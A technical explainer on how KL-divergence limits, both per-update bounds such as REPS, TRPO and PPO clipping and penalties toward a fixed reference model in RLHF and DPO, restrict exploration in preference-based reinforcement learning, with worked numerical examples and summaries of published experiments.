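# How KL Constraints Limit Exploration in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning

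## Learning from comparisons, and the two places where a KL limit enters

In preference-based reinforcement learning (PbRL), a system learns what to do from comparisons between examples of its own behaviour. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer writes a reward function, a formula that gives each action a number, and the system learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. For many goals, such a formula is hard to write. A person can often tell which of two summaries is better, for example, without being able to write down a score for summaries. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) traces PbRL to two research groups that introduced the idea independently in 2011. The name reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) came later and spread with the training of language models. The survey treats RLHF as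 the wider term, which also covers learning from corrections and written feedback, but many papers use the two names interchangeably.

The system learns a policy, which is a rule giving the probability of each action in a situation or, for a language model, of each response to a prompt. Most PbRL methods limit how far training may move the policy, and they usually measure the distance by Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. The limit guards against over-optimisation, in which learned scores go up while real quality goes down. But a policy that must stay near its starting point mostly produces the kind of behaviour it produced before.

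### The loop

In the version most common today, PbRL repeats four steps:

1. The current policy produces a set of behaviours, such as clips of a simulated robot or several responses to one prompt.
2. A person compares two of them and picks the better one.
3. A supervised learning step fits a reward model, a function that scores single behaviours, to all the comparisons so far.
4. A reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy so that its behaviours score higher.

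Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, scaled this loop up to deep neural networks. Human raters compared pairs of clips one to two seconds long. On eight simulated robotics tasks, 700 comparisons nearly matched training on the true reward, but on seven Atari games, 5,500 comparisons gave more mixed results. The raters saw less than 1% of the agent's interactions with its environment. This was enough because a reward model can score any number of behaviours that nobody has looked at, which is the main reason for having one. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, applied the loop to a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2, with labellers choosing the best of four responses.

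To get from choices to scores, both groups used the Bradley–Terry model or a direct extension of it. For two behaviours A and B with scores r(A) and r(B), the probability that the evaluator prefers A is

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)} + e^{r(B)}}$$

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the model predicts that the evaluator will pick A 73% of the time. Scores of 102 and 101 give the same prediction because only the difference matters. A difference of 3 raises the probability to 95%. Fitting the reward model means finding scores that make the evaluator's choices as probable as possible. Christiano and colleagues compare the result to Elo ratings in chess. They also built in a 10% chance that the evaluator answers at random, since people make mistakes even when one clip is far better than the other.

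### Two things to explore

In ordinary reinforcement learning, trying an unfamiliar action reveals both its outcome and its reward. In PbRL it reveals only the outcome, and learning what the evaluator thinks of that outcome requires a comparison. *A Survey of Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (Wirth, Akrour and colleagues, 2017) therefore distinguishes exploring the system dynamics (how the environment responds to actions) from exploring the expert's preference function. For a language model the dynamics are trivial, since writing a word simply adds it to the text. The first kind of exploration then means searching the response space for good responses that the policy hardly ever writes.

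Most of the algorithms in that survey explore passively. They rely on the policy's randomness to produce new behaviour, on the assumption that this will also explore the evaluator's preferences well enough. A KL limit makes that assumption less plausible, because it narrows the range of behaviour that the policy produces and the evaluator sees.

How much we learn from a comparison depends heavily on the pair being compared. *Reviving The Classics* (Shen, Sun and Ton, 2025) measures this with Fisher information, a standard measure of how much an observation reveals about a model's parameters. For a Bradley–Terry model that is linear in its features, the information from one comparison is the squared difference between the two behaviours' features (a matrix, when there are several features) multiplied by p(1 − p), where p is the probability that the evaluator picks the first. With a single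 feature whose weight is one, a pair that differs by 0.1 carries 0.0025 units of information, and a pair that differs by 2 carries 0.42. At a difference of 10, the information falls to 0.0045 because the outcome is nearly certain. Shen and colleagues give the example of a chess champion playing a novice, where the result reveals little about the strength of either.

Near-identical pairs are the more pressing problem for a policy under a tight KL limit. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the prompt asks whether a remark about drinking water was positive or negative. Among sixteen sampled responses, the least informative pair was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", while the most informative was "positive" and "Neutral." Labels on similar pairs are also noisy. Ziegler and colleagues, who drew their pairs from a single policy,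 agreed even among themselves on only about 60% of four-way choices, where guessing would give 25%.

A pair of poor behaviours poses a different problem, because even an accurate label can mislead the reward model when it only ranks two failures and doesn't show what success looks like. When Christiano and colleagues collected comparisons only at the start of training, their agent for the table-tennis game Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, and played endless rallies. Presumably the early clips held too little evidence about winning. According to *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025), direct preference optimization, which trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model, is limited by the quality of the preferred responses, while the quality of the rejected ones often matters much less. A separate reward model can in principle give its top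 score to something better than anything in its data, but the result then depends on how well the model extrapolates. Wirth and colleagues therefore want new behaviours to be both different from the existing ones and close to optimal, but these requirements conflict when the policy is still bad.

### Measuring distance between policies

For two probability distributions P and Q over the same outcomes, the KL divergence is

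$$\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_x P(x)\,\ln\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

The KL divergence between two distributions P and Q is zero when they are identical and grows as they become more different. It is measured in nats when computed with natural logarithms. Swapping P and Q generally changes its value, so it isn't a true distance, and the order matters a good deal for exploration.

Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, and the original policy gives them probabilities of 0.50, 0.49 and 0.01. One new policy makes the third response much more likely, and another reduces the probability of the second to nearly zero.

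| New policy | Probabilities | KL(new‖original) | KL(original‖new) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes up the rare response | 0.25, 0.25, 0.50 | 1.61 | 0.64 |
| Drops a common response | 0.98, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.62 | 1.57 |

KL divergence with the new policy first is large when the new policy favors responses the original rarely gave, while with the original first it is large when the new policy stops giving responses the original often gave. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, calls the first order reverse KL and notes that it is the usual choice for a penalty toward a reference model. It is practical because the trainer can estimate it by sampling from the new policy and averaging the difference in log-probabilities, but it penalizes the discovery of rare responses most heavily. Some algorithms that limit single updates use the other order. Asghari and colleagues also use it,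 but they replace the original policy with a moving average of the policy's past parameters.

### Three policies and two limits

The behaviour policy generated the data, and the target policy is the one that training is improving. A penalty keeps the target policy close to the reference policy, π_ref. The reference policy is usually the model that training started from, though Lambert notes that it can also be an earlier checkpoint from reinforcement learning.

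At the start of a run like that of Ziegler and colleagues, the target, behaviour and reference policies are the same model. The first gradient step moves the target away from the other two. When the target generates the next batch, it becomes the behaviour policy again, while the reference stays fixed. The comparisons and the responses scored by the reward model can also come from different behaviour policies. In offline RLHF, all the comparisons come from the starting model, even while the target generates fresh responses for scoring. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) uses π_ref for the source of the comparisons as well, while allowing that in practice this source may be a mixture of policies. In that setting, distance from the reference is also distance from the reward model's data, but this no longer holds when fresh comparisons are collected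 from the target.

Large-scale training now often deliberately separates the behaviour and target policies. In asynchronous training, generation and learning run at the same time to speed up training, so a batch can contain responses from several older versions of the policy. *DORA* (2026) describes one such system, which limits how many versions behind the data can be. Zhang (2026) points out in *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* that the two policies can differ even when their parameters are identical, because the software that generates responses and the software that trains on them can compute slightly different probabilities.

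A KL limit can hold the target to either of the other two policies. The update bound, δ, restricts the distance from the behaviour policy. Relative entropy policy search used such a bound in robotics, and the best-known form for neural networks comes from *Trust Region Policy Optimization* (2015), usually shortened to TRPO:

$$\text{maximise } L(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{old}}\,\|\,\pi) \le \delta$$

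Here L estimates the new policy's performance from data that the old policy collected, and the KL term is an average over the situations the old policy visited. The estimate is trustworthy only while the two policies behave alike. The reference penalty, β, enters a different objective:

$$\text{maximise } \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

The two formulas differ in form as well as in which policy they measure from. A hard bound allows movement up to δ without penalty and forbids it beyond that, however large the gain. A penalty has no such cutoff. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes β as a price on movement away from the reference. With β at 0.1, taking up the rare response in the table subtracts 0.16 units of reward, so it is worthwhile if average reward rises by more than that. Either form can be used with either policy. The theory behind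 TRPO suggests a penalty on the distance from the old policy, but according to *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017), TRPO uses a bound because it is hard to find one β that works across different problems, or even throughout a single run.

The limits also add up differently over time. Raising the chance of the rare response from 1% to 50% is a change of 0.64 nats in the direction TRPO measures, so a bound of 0.1 rules it out as a single update. Three updates can get there, passing through 12% and 30%, because each step is less than 0.1 nats and each new policy becomes the centre of the next bound. A reference penalty always depends on the full distance from the starting policy, no matter how many updates it took to cover it. Many language-model runs use both kinds of limit. Ziegler and colleagues combined a reference penalty with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a successor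 to TRPO that keeps each update small, typically by clipping the ratio of new to old probabilities.

One KL limit may not substitute for the other. *Stable Asynchrony* (2026) reports that stale behaviour data made training collapse when a 1.5-billion-parameter model was tested on school mathematics problems. Adding a reference penalty with β = 0.001 did not prevent the collapse, and it lowered the best accuracy the model reached. The test used one small model and one rather weak coefficient, so a stronger penalty might have done better. Still, the result is what one would expect, because the penalty acts on the target policy's distance from the starting model, and the problem was the mismatch between the target policy and its out-of-date data.

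Hilton (2021), in *Batch size-invariance for policy optimization*, observes that the "old" policy in methods like PPO serves two purposes. It corrects for the source of the data by reweighting each sample, which requires the true behaviour policy. It is also the point from which the algorithm measures the size of the update, and any recent policy can serve as that point. With stale data, PPO's performance fell off quickly unless the algorithm used a different policy for each purpose.

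### Three costs

"Sample efficiency" can refer to human comparisons, generated behaviours or gradient steps, and a method may need few of one and many of another. For their writing-style tasks, Ziegler and colleagues got good results from 5,000 human choices, but the same runs used 2 million generated responses and about 7,800 gradient steps (estimated from their batch size of 1,024 and four passes over each batch). Their summarisation models needed 60,000 human choices, also with 2 million generated responses.

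Whether to economise on labels or on computing depends on their prices. Wirth and colleagues regard the expert's time as scarce and say a machine can produce trajectories largely unattended. For an Atari game, Christiano and colleagues put the labour for 5,000 labels at about $36, at the US minimum wage, and the computing at about $25. Where labels are more expensive, it makes sense to generate more samples and request fewer labels. Asghari and colleagues drew sixteen responses to each prompt and requested a comparison of only the pair on which their reward model was least certain. With fewer than 20,000 comparisons they matched an offline method that used 200,000, though the evaluator was a simulator built on a larger model, and part of the gain came from updating the policy continually as comparisons arrived.

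A KL limit can reduce one of these requirements while increasing another. A tight bound on each update keeps each batch reliable for choosing the next step, but the policy then needs more batches to make the same overall change (three instead of one in the example above). A strong reference penalty keeps the policy close to behaviour that evaluators have already compared, which can reduce the number of new comparisons needed. But it also means generating more responses before an unlikely one appears. A response with a 1% chance takes 100 draws on average to appear once, compared with two draws at 50%.

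Whether old comparisons are enough also depends on the task. For the style tasks, Ziegler and colleagues found that 5,000 comparisons between outputs of the starting model worked about as well as comparisons collected throughout training. For summaries of Reddit posts, labellers preferred the policy trained with fresh comparisons to the one trained with old comparisons 71% of the time.

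## Bounding each update by its distance from the data-collecting policy

The update bound came into PbRL from robotics. In trial-and-error learning, each improvement concentrates a policy on fewer actions, and if this happens too early, the policy stops exploring alternatives. *Relative Entropy Policy Search* (Peters, Mülling and Altün, 2010) linked this premature convergence to the information lost in each policy improvement and proposed limiting that loss. Its method, REPS, caps the relative entropy (KL divergence) between the old policy and the new one.

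*Model-Free Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Wirth, Fürnkranz and Neumann, 2016) builds a PbRL algorithm on REPS. Its use of preferences gives a second reason to bound each update, because a policy that loses its randomness slowly keeps producing varied trajectories (complete runs of behaviour), which make informative comparisons. The bound, δ, therefore controls both how fast the policy improves and what the expert compares.

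### From δ to a new policy

The algorithm, actor-critic REPS or AC-REPS, first fits a reward model to the comparisons collected so far. It then estimates Q(s, a), the total reward to expect after taking action a in situation s and following the current policy from there, with later rewards counting for less. Finally it looks for a new distribution p over pairs of situation and action:

$$\text{maximise } \sum_{s,a} p(s,a)\,Q(s,a) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) \le \delta$$

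Here q is the distribution that the current policy produces. A further constraint makes the average features of the situations under p match those the policy actually met. Without it, the optimiser could raise the expected Q-value just by assuming that the robot starts out in better situations. The solution is

$$p(s,a) \propto q(s,a)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{Q(s,a)-V(s)}{\eta}\right)$$

where V(s) is a baseline for each situation. Every action keeps its old probability, multiplied by a factor that grows with its Q-value. The temperature η determines how strongly. If one action's Q-value is higher than another's by one, it gains on the other by a factor of 2.7 at η = 1, but only 1.3 at η = 4.

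Nobody has to choose η, because it follows from δ. The algorithm finds it by minimising what optimisation theory calls the dual function, which for a single situation is

$$g(\eta) = \eta\,\delta + \eta \ln \sum_a q(a)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{Q(a)}{\eta}\right)$$

The slope of g at η is δ minus the KL divergence between the policy that η produces and the old policy. At the minimum the slope is zero, so this divergence is exactly δ. Suppose there are three actions with Q-values of 0, 1 and 2, and the old policy mostly takes the worst one.

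| | Action 1 (Q = 0) | Action 2 (Q = 1) | Action 3 (Q = 2) | Average Q | KL from old policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old policy | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0 |
| New policy, η = 4 | 0.52 | 0.33 | 0.14 | 0.62 | 0.016 |
| New policy, η = 1 | 0.28 | 0.38 | 0.34 | 1.06 | 0.30 |

A δ of 0.30 thus gives a temperature of about 1, and a δ of 0.016 gives about 4.

According to Wirth and colleagues, older ways of keeping a policy random, such as a softmax rule, control the trade-off only indirectly and are much harder to tune. The scale of the Q-values is probably one reason. AC-REPS refits its reward model after every comparison, and a refit may double all the Q-values. At a fixed temperature, the policy would then become greedier for no good reason. With a fixed δ, η doubles too, and the new policy is the same as it would have been without the doubling.

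The formula multiplies existing probabilities, so an action with zero probability stays at zero. With continuous actions, the algorithm applies the formula only to actions it has sampled. It gives each sample the weight exp((Q − V)/η) and fits a new policy to the weighted samples using a Gaussian process (a flexible method for fitting curves). Unsampled actions gain probability only through this fit.

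### Several updates in a row

The difference between a loose and a tight bound becomes clear over several updates. If the Q-values stay the same and each update changes the policy as much as its bound allows, the probabilities of the three actions change as follows.

| After update | δ = 0.30 | δ = 0.016 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.28, 0.38, 0.34 | 0.52, 0.33, 0.14 |
| 2 | 0.06, 0.24, 0.70 | 0.44, 0.36, 0.20 |
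| 3 | 0.0001, 0.01, 0.99 | 0.37, 0.38, 0.26 |
| 9 | 0, 0, 1 | 0.05, 0.23, 0.72 |

Both columns follow the same path because several small updates multiply out to one large one. The tight bound only divides the path into more updates, and the policy collects new data for each one. Wirth and colleagues collected ten trajectories and one comparison per update. At that rate, getting the third action to 70% takes 20 trajectories and two comparisons under the loose bound, and 90 trajectories and nine comparisons under the tight one.

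The extra stops are a waste if the Q-values are right, but early in PbRL the Q-values rest on a handful of comparisons and may well be wrong. Suppose later comparisons show that the first action was the best one. The policy still takes it 37% of the time after three tight updates, but only about once in 9,000 tries after three loose ones. The KL bound does not limit the fourth loose update, since moving the last 1% of probability to the third action requires a KL divergence of only 0.013 nats. That update sets the probabilities of the first two actions to zero, and the formula can never raise them again.

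### What the experiments showed

Wirth and colleagues tested AC-REPS on four simulated tasks. The expert was a program that always preferred the trajectory with the higher true reward. Runs lasted between 15 and about 40 updates. In the gridworld task, AC-REPS did better than programming by feedback, an earlier algorithm designed to seek out informative behaviour. On the pendulum task, every version quickly reached a score of about −1,900 but improved little after that.

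The clearest gain was on acrobot, where a two-link arm has to swing its tip above a line. The median score after 15 updates was −211.3, compared with −385.2 for every-visit preference Monte Carlo (EPMC), an older method from the same group. The score drops by one point per time step, so the arm needed about 211 steps instead of 385. Wirth later acknowledged that some of the gain may have come from the more flexible policy rather than the bound.

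Wirth and colleagues concluded that complex directed exploration might be unnecessary, and that random exploration is enough if one can control how quickly it gives way to exploitation. The 2016 experiments can't establish this because the paper reports no comparison between different values of δ, which the researchers tuned by hand. With a human expert, testing each value would also require a new set of preference comparisons.

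A year later, Wirth (2017), in *Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, did vary the bound, from 0.1 to 0.5, on the same four tasks.

| Task | What the learner has to do | Effect of δ between 0.1 and 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Gridworld | Reach the most valuable cells of a 5 × 5 grid | Converged at every value, with the best trade-off near 0.3 |
| Bicycle | Keep a moving bicycle upright | Little effect |
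| Acrobot | Swing up a two-link arm by driving only the middle joint | Little effect; quick early progress, then a stall |
| Swing-up | Raise a pendulum with a motor too weak to lift it directly | Better from 0.1 to 0.2, clearly worse towards 0.4 |

Wirth attributes the best results at intermediate values of δ to two requirements for a useful comparison. New trajectories should differ from those the expert has already seen, which calls for a large δ. They should also differ from one another so that there is a good pair to compare, which calls for a small δ. On the swing-up task, trajectories from very small updates also contained too little information to change the reward model much, so it shifted only after several updates had accumulated.

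The sweep probably understates the harm done by a loose bound, because the 2017 version of the algorithm could undo bad updates. Before each update, it re-scored all its earlier policies with the latest reward model and restarted from the best one. In the gridworld, it went back 4.4 updates on average at δ = 0.5, compared with 2.6 at δ = 0.1. Wirth tried nothing below 0.1, so the results don't show how much harm a very tight bound does.

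The tasks also required little exploration. On the bicycle task, five comparisons were usually enough, and Wirth concludes that exploration methods are unimportant there. On Acrobot, the researchers made sure that every run met a usable comparison within its first three updates. This removed much of the difficulty of finding a first success, where undirected exploration is weakest. Without that help, Acrobot would have been a hard test, because a random policy rarely gets the arm above the line within 500 steps and the expert has no basis for choosing between two failed attempts.

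Some of Wirth's own results count against the 2016 conclusion. In the gridworld, adding a bonus for uncertain rewards sped up learning and helped the worst quarter of runs, which could otherwise settle on a poor policy. In a version of the bicycle task where the simulated expert sometimes erred, AC-REPS beat programming by feedback in the median run but had trouble converging in its worst runs. Wirth's explanation is that undirected exploration produces similar trajectories, and an expert is more likely to rank similar trajectories wrongly. (Programming by feedback had only 10 trials against 30, so its worst runs may simply not have shown up.)

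The thesis still defends undirected exploration, but now only if the algorithm chooses its comparisons well. It also concedes that the search may settle on a poor policy if the samples never show what the expert wants. So bounding how fast the policy changes seems to be enough on small tasks where random behaviour already produces outcomes worth comparing, and the exact value of δ then matters little.

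### TRPO and a reward that keeps changing

Christiano and colleagues used TRPO, which bounds each update, to train robots with dozens of degrees of freedom. TRPO measures KL divergence with the old policy first, whereas REPS puts the new policy first. In TRPO's order, the divergence grows sharply as the new policy abandons an action the old policy used, and it is infinite if that action's probability reaches exactly zero. The third loose update in the example has a divergence of 0.30 nats in REPS's order but 0.83 in TRPO's, so a TRPO bound of 0.30 would have ruled it out.

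The theory gives little help in choosing δ. *Trust Region Policy Optimization* proves that the new policy's true performance is at least the estimate L minus a constant C times the largest KL divergence in any situation. The constant is

$$C = \frac{4\gamma A_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

where γ is the discount on future rewards and A_max is the largest amount by which any single action is better or worse than the policy's average. With γ = 0.99 and A_max = 1, C is 39,600, and a divergence of only 0.01 nats takes 396 off the guaranteed performance. Steps small enough to satisfy this guarantee would be tiny, so TRPO leaves δ to the user.

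*Easy Monotonic Policy Iteration* (2016) derives the guarantee that remains when each update is limited to a KL divergence of δ. The worst-case loss in performance from one update is proportional to the square root of 2δ, so halving that loss requires cutting δ to a quarter. At γ = 0.99 the worst-case bound is far too large to be informative, and in practice people choose δ by trial and error.

In PbRL, the reward function changes every time new comparisons arrive. Christiano and colleagues note that TRPO relies on its trust region (the set of policies within the bound) for exploration, and that this may not provide enough exploration when the reward function is changing. They therefore adjusted only the entropy bonus, a term that rewards the policy for staying random, setting it to 0.01 on most tasks and 0.001 on the swimmer.

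Suppose that, in the three-action example, new comparisons reverse the Q-values after the loose policy has made its three updates. Four more updates of the same size would bring the first action back above 60%, but this assumes an accurate Q-value for an action the policy takes once in 9,000 tries. TRPO estimates values from its latest batch, which may not contain the action at all. AC-REPS is less exposed to this problem because it reuses data from all its earlier policies. An entropy bonus also helps by keeping actions from becoming that rare.

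*Reward Uncertainty for Exploration in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) criticises exploration of this kind for not using information from human preferences. This is slightly overstated, since the comparisons shape the reward model and so influence where the policy goes. But neither the REPS bound nor TRPO's directs the policy towards behaviour whose value is still uncertain.

### Clipping as an update bound

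Most later work replaced TRPO with PPO, which is simpler to run. Its usual version has no explicit KL term. For each sampled action, it maximises

$$\min\big(w\,A,\ \mathrm{clip}(w,\,1-c,\,1+c)\,A\big)$$

where w is the action's new probability divided by its old one, A is its advantage (how much better it did than the policy's average), and c is usually 0.2. Once the probability of a good action has risen by 20%, the objective gives no reason to raise it further. The same holds for a bad action whose probability has fallen by 20%. If the policy has moved the wrong way, by making a bad action more likely for instance, the full gradient remains and can correct the mistake.

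The limit is relative to each action's current probability, so rare actions can gain only a little probability per batch. An action at 50% can rise to 60% in one batch, but an action at 1% can rise only to 1.2%. If every batch stopped exactly at the limit, going from 1% to 50% would take 22 batches, compared with three under the KL bound of 0.1 in the previous section. Real runs often overshoot because all actions share the same network, so gradients from other samples can keep changing an action's probability after it reaches the limit. Still, a policy trained with clipping has to sample a rare successful action many times before that action becomes common.

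Colletti and Holzinger (2026) show in *KLip-PPO* that a KL penalty can produce exactly the same gradient as clipped PPO if its coefficient β varies from sample to sample. The penalty, which is on the distance from the behaviour policy, changes each sample's advantage from A to A + β/w. Setting β to −wA for the samples that clipping excludes from the gradient makes their advantage zero, and setting β to zero for all others leaves their advantage unchanged.

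Colletti and Holzinger also ran both versions on simulated robots, and the scores were the same because the gradients are identical. They then compared clipping with ordinary KL penalties, which use one coefficient for the whole batch. On Ant, a four-legged robot, clipping scored 2,193, compared with 16 for a fixed coefficient and 159 for one adjusted during training. On Humanoid, the scores were 660, 342 and 553, in the same order. On easier tasks such as HalfCheetah and Walker2d, there was no clear difference. They argue that a single coefficient strong enough to restrain the few samples that have moved too far also holds back all the others.

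Calling the clip a KL penalty is somewhat loose, because the coefficient that reproduces clipping is negative for a good action, while a real penalty has a positive coefficient. The identity describes something closer to a switch for individual samples. The experiments also used known reward functions, so they don't show how either method performs with a reward model that changes during training.

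### When no new data can arrive

All these methods can tolerate a bound that is somewhat too tight, because it is re-centred on the updated policy when the next batch is collected. In offline PbRL, the comparisons come from a fixed dataset, so the bound stays centred on whatever behaviour policy produced that dataset. An action outside the bound stays outside, and no new comparisons are collected that could show it was worth trying.

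The usual approach is to train a policy to imitate the dataset, then maximise the learned reward minus a coefficient α times the KL divergence from the imitation policy. Xu, Suresh and colleagues (2024), in *Two-Step Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Actions*, replace the penalty with a constraint. Their method, PRC, maximises the learned reward using only actions that the imitation policy would take with at least a certain probability.

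The three actions from before show how the two differ. Suppose they make up 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10 of the dataset and have learned Q-values of 0, 1 and 2. A KL penalty with α = 1 has the same solution as REPS at η = 1, so it gives probabilities of 0.28, 0.38 and 0.34 and an average value of 1.06. A rule that excludes actions making up less than 20% of the dataset rules out the third action and puts all the probability on the second, for an average of 1.00. If the learned values are right, the penalty does slightly better. But if the third action, which has the least data, is really worth 0, the penalised policy averages only 0.38, while the restricted one still averages 1.00. If the third action is instead worth 10, the restricted learner never tries it and so can't correct its estimate.

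Xu and colleagues tested PRC on nine datasets of simulated robot movement, each with a million labelled pairs of 20-step clips. A program generated the labels from the true rewards, with some randomness.

| Method | Total score over nine datasets |
|---|---|
| Imitating the dataset | 439.0 |
| Learned reward, no limit | 521.3 |
| Learned reward, KL penalty | 530.2 |
| Learned reward, PRC | 669.6 |
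| Standard offline method with the true rewards | 730.5 |

The KL penalty barely improved on having no limit. It beat PRC on two of the three datasets for Hopper, a one-legged robot, by 73.5 to 71 and by 53.1 to 47, but both differences are within the spread between runs. PRC's largest lead was on a Walker2d dataset, at 87.9 to 45.4. Part of PRC's advantage seems to come from easier optimisation, since in most cases it also scored higher on the learned reward, even though the other methods were less restricted in maximising it.

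These scores describe the best policy that each method reached at any point in training. Identifying that policy requires the true reward, which someone with only a preference dataset doesn't have. The comparisons were fixed, but the learner could still try actions in the simulator, so the setting was not fully offline. With a real robot and no simulator, the learner would also have to learn the effects of its actions from the dataset.

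For continuous actions, PRC approximates the allowed set by a box around a single predicted action, with the same radius r in every dimension. This suits a dataset in which behaviour clusters around one choice. If half of the trajectories pass an obstacle on the left and half on the right, the predicted action may lie between them and steer into the obstacle. A larger r would allow both routes, but also more actions that were never compared in the reward model's training data.

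## What a penalty toward a fixed reference model puts out of reach

A reference penalty stays centred on one model, whereas an update bound moves with the policy. The best policy under the penalty stays the same however long training runs, and a few lines of algebra give its exact form.

### The optimum in closed form

For a single prompt, the RLHF objective is

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r(y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) = -\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\!\left[\ln \pi(y) - \ln \pi_{\text{ref}}(y) - \frac{r(y)}{\beta}\right]$$

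Now define a new policy by multiplying each response's reference probability by exp(r/β):

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(y)}{\beta}\right)$$

Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. Taking logarithms and substituting gives

$$J(\pi) = \beta \ln Z - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

The first term doesn't depend on π. The KL divergence in the second is never negative and is zero only when π equals π*, so π* is the optimum. Lambert calls it the "reward-tilted reference" in *Lecture 10*. π* stays close to the reference when β is large and concentrates on the highest-scoring responses when β is small.

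The formula is the REPS update with β in place of the temperature η and the reference model in place of the old policy. But REPS reweights the latest policy at every update, while the reference penalty allows only one reweighting of the reference model.

*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) treats the reference model as a prior belief and exp(r/β) as evidence that updates it. Without the penalty, the best policy would produce only the highest-scoring response, even if the reward were perfect and the search exhaustive. The paper also separates two tasks that the RL framing combines, choosing a target distribution and training a model to match it. The penalty helps determine the target, but whether training reaches it depends largely on which responses the policy samples.

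### DPO's implicit reward

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, turned the formula around to express the reward in terms of the optimal policy:

$$r(y) = \beta \ln \frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} + \beta \ln Z$$

Z is a sum over every possible response, which makes it very expensive to estimate. But it is the same for all responses to a prompt, and the Bradley–Terry model uses only differences in reward, so it cancels. The probability that an evaluator prefers A to B becomes

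$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\!\left(\beta \ln \frac{\pi(A)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(A)} - \beta \ln \frac{\pi(B)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(B)}\right), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

Direct preference optimization (DPO) adjusts π to maximize the probability that this formula assigns to the evaluators' choices. The term β ln(π/π_ref) is the implicit reward. Each update raises the probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the other, most strongly for pairs that the implicit reward ranks wrongly. Rafailov and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, this form can represent any set of Bradley–Terry preferences, so DPO loses no generality by omitting the separate reward model.

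The same formula relates evaluators' preferences to the policy's probabilities. Suppose evaluators prefer A to B 80% of the time, which means odds of 4 to 1 and a reward difference of ln 4, or about 1.39. At β = 1, the optimal policy multiplies the reference model's odds of A over B by 4. At β = 0.1, it multiplies them by 4¹⁰, or about a million.

DPO needs no new samples during training, which saves a lot of computation but leaves it dependent on the responses in its dataset. In the standard recipe, both responses in each pair come from the reference model. A good response that the reference model never generated won't be in the dataset, so DPO can make it more likely only by generalising from the responses it trains on.

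### A one-in-a-million response

Suppose the reference gives one good response a probability of 10⁻⁶, and all other responses share the same lower reward. For the optimal policy to choose the good response half the time, the factor exp(r/β) has to overcome odds of a million to one. The required reward advantage is

$$\Delta r = \beta \ln 10^6 \approx 13.8\,\beta$$

and the distance from the reference is

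$$\tfrac12 \ln\frac{0.5}{10^{-6}} + \tfrac12 \ln\frac{0.5}{1-10^{-6}} \approx 6.56 - 0.35 \approx 6.2 \text{ nats}$$

The change is quite abrupt as the advantage grows:

| Reward advantage | Probability at the optimum | KL from the reference (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 5β | 0.015% | 0.0006 |
| 10β | 2.2% | 0.19 |
| 13.8β | 50% | 6.2 |
| 18β | 98.5% | 13.5 |

The penalty puts the rare response out of reach only if β is large. At β = 0.1, 13.8β is 1.38 units of reward, so evaluators need to prefer the rare response to the usual ones only about 80% of the time. At β = 1, it is 13.8 units, and they would have to prefer the rare response in all but about one comparison in a million.

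But a policy that samples like the reference needs a million draws on average to find the response once. The chance of it appearing at least once in n draws is 1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)ⁿ, which is 0.0016% for sixteen draws, 63% for a million and 95% for three million. If all 2 million responses in one of Ziegler and colleagues' runs had answered this one prompt, the good response would have appeared about twice.

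Lowering β doesn't make a rare, high-reward response any more likely to be sampled at the start of training, because the policy begins as a copy of the reference. An algorithm such as PPO learns only from the responses it samples, so the high reward has no effect until the response appears. Training can still reach it in stages if similar but more common responses also score well, because reinforcing those may make the rare one more likely. If none of the similar responses scores better than average, training depends on sampling the rare one by luck.

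*Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (2025) makes a related distinction between data and computation for linear softmax policies, a simple policy class. Without good coverage by the reference, a learner can still learn from little data, but not with a reasonable amount of computation. It may need very few labels to recognise a good response, yet have to search for a very long time before finding one to label.

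### Best-of-n sampling as a scale for KL

Best-of-n sampling draws n responses from the reference and keeps the one with the highest score. It involves no training, and researchers often use it to give KL values a scale, with the formula

$$\mathrm{KL} = \ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

This gives 0.64 nats for n = 4, 1.8 for n = 16 and 5.9 for n = 1,000. The 6.2 nats in the example correspond to choosing the best of about 1,360 responses.

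However, 1,360 draws would include the one-in-a-million response only 0.14% of the time, and an even chance of including it would take about 693,000 draws. A policy can move 6.2 nats from the reference by favouring roughly the top thousandth of what the reference already produces, or by putting half its probability on a response the reference almost never produces. The second policy is far harder to find by sampling.

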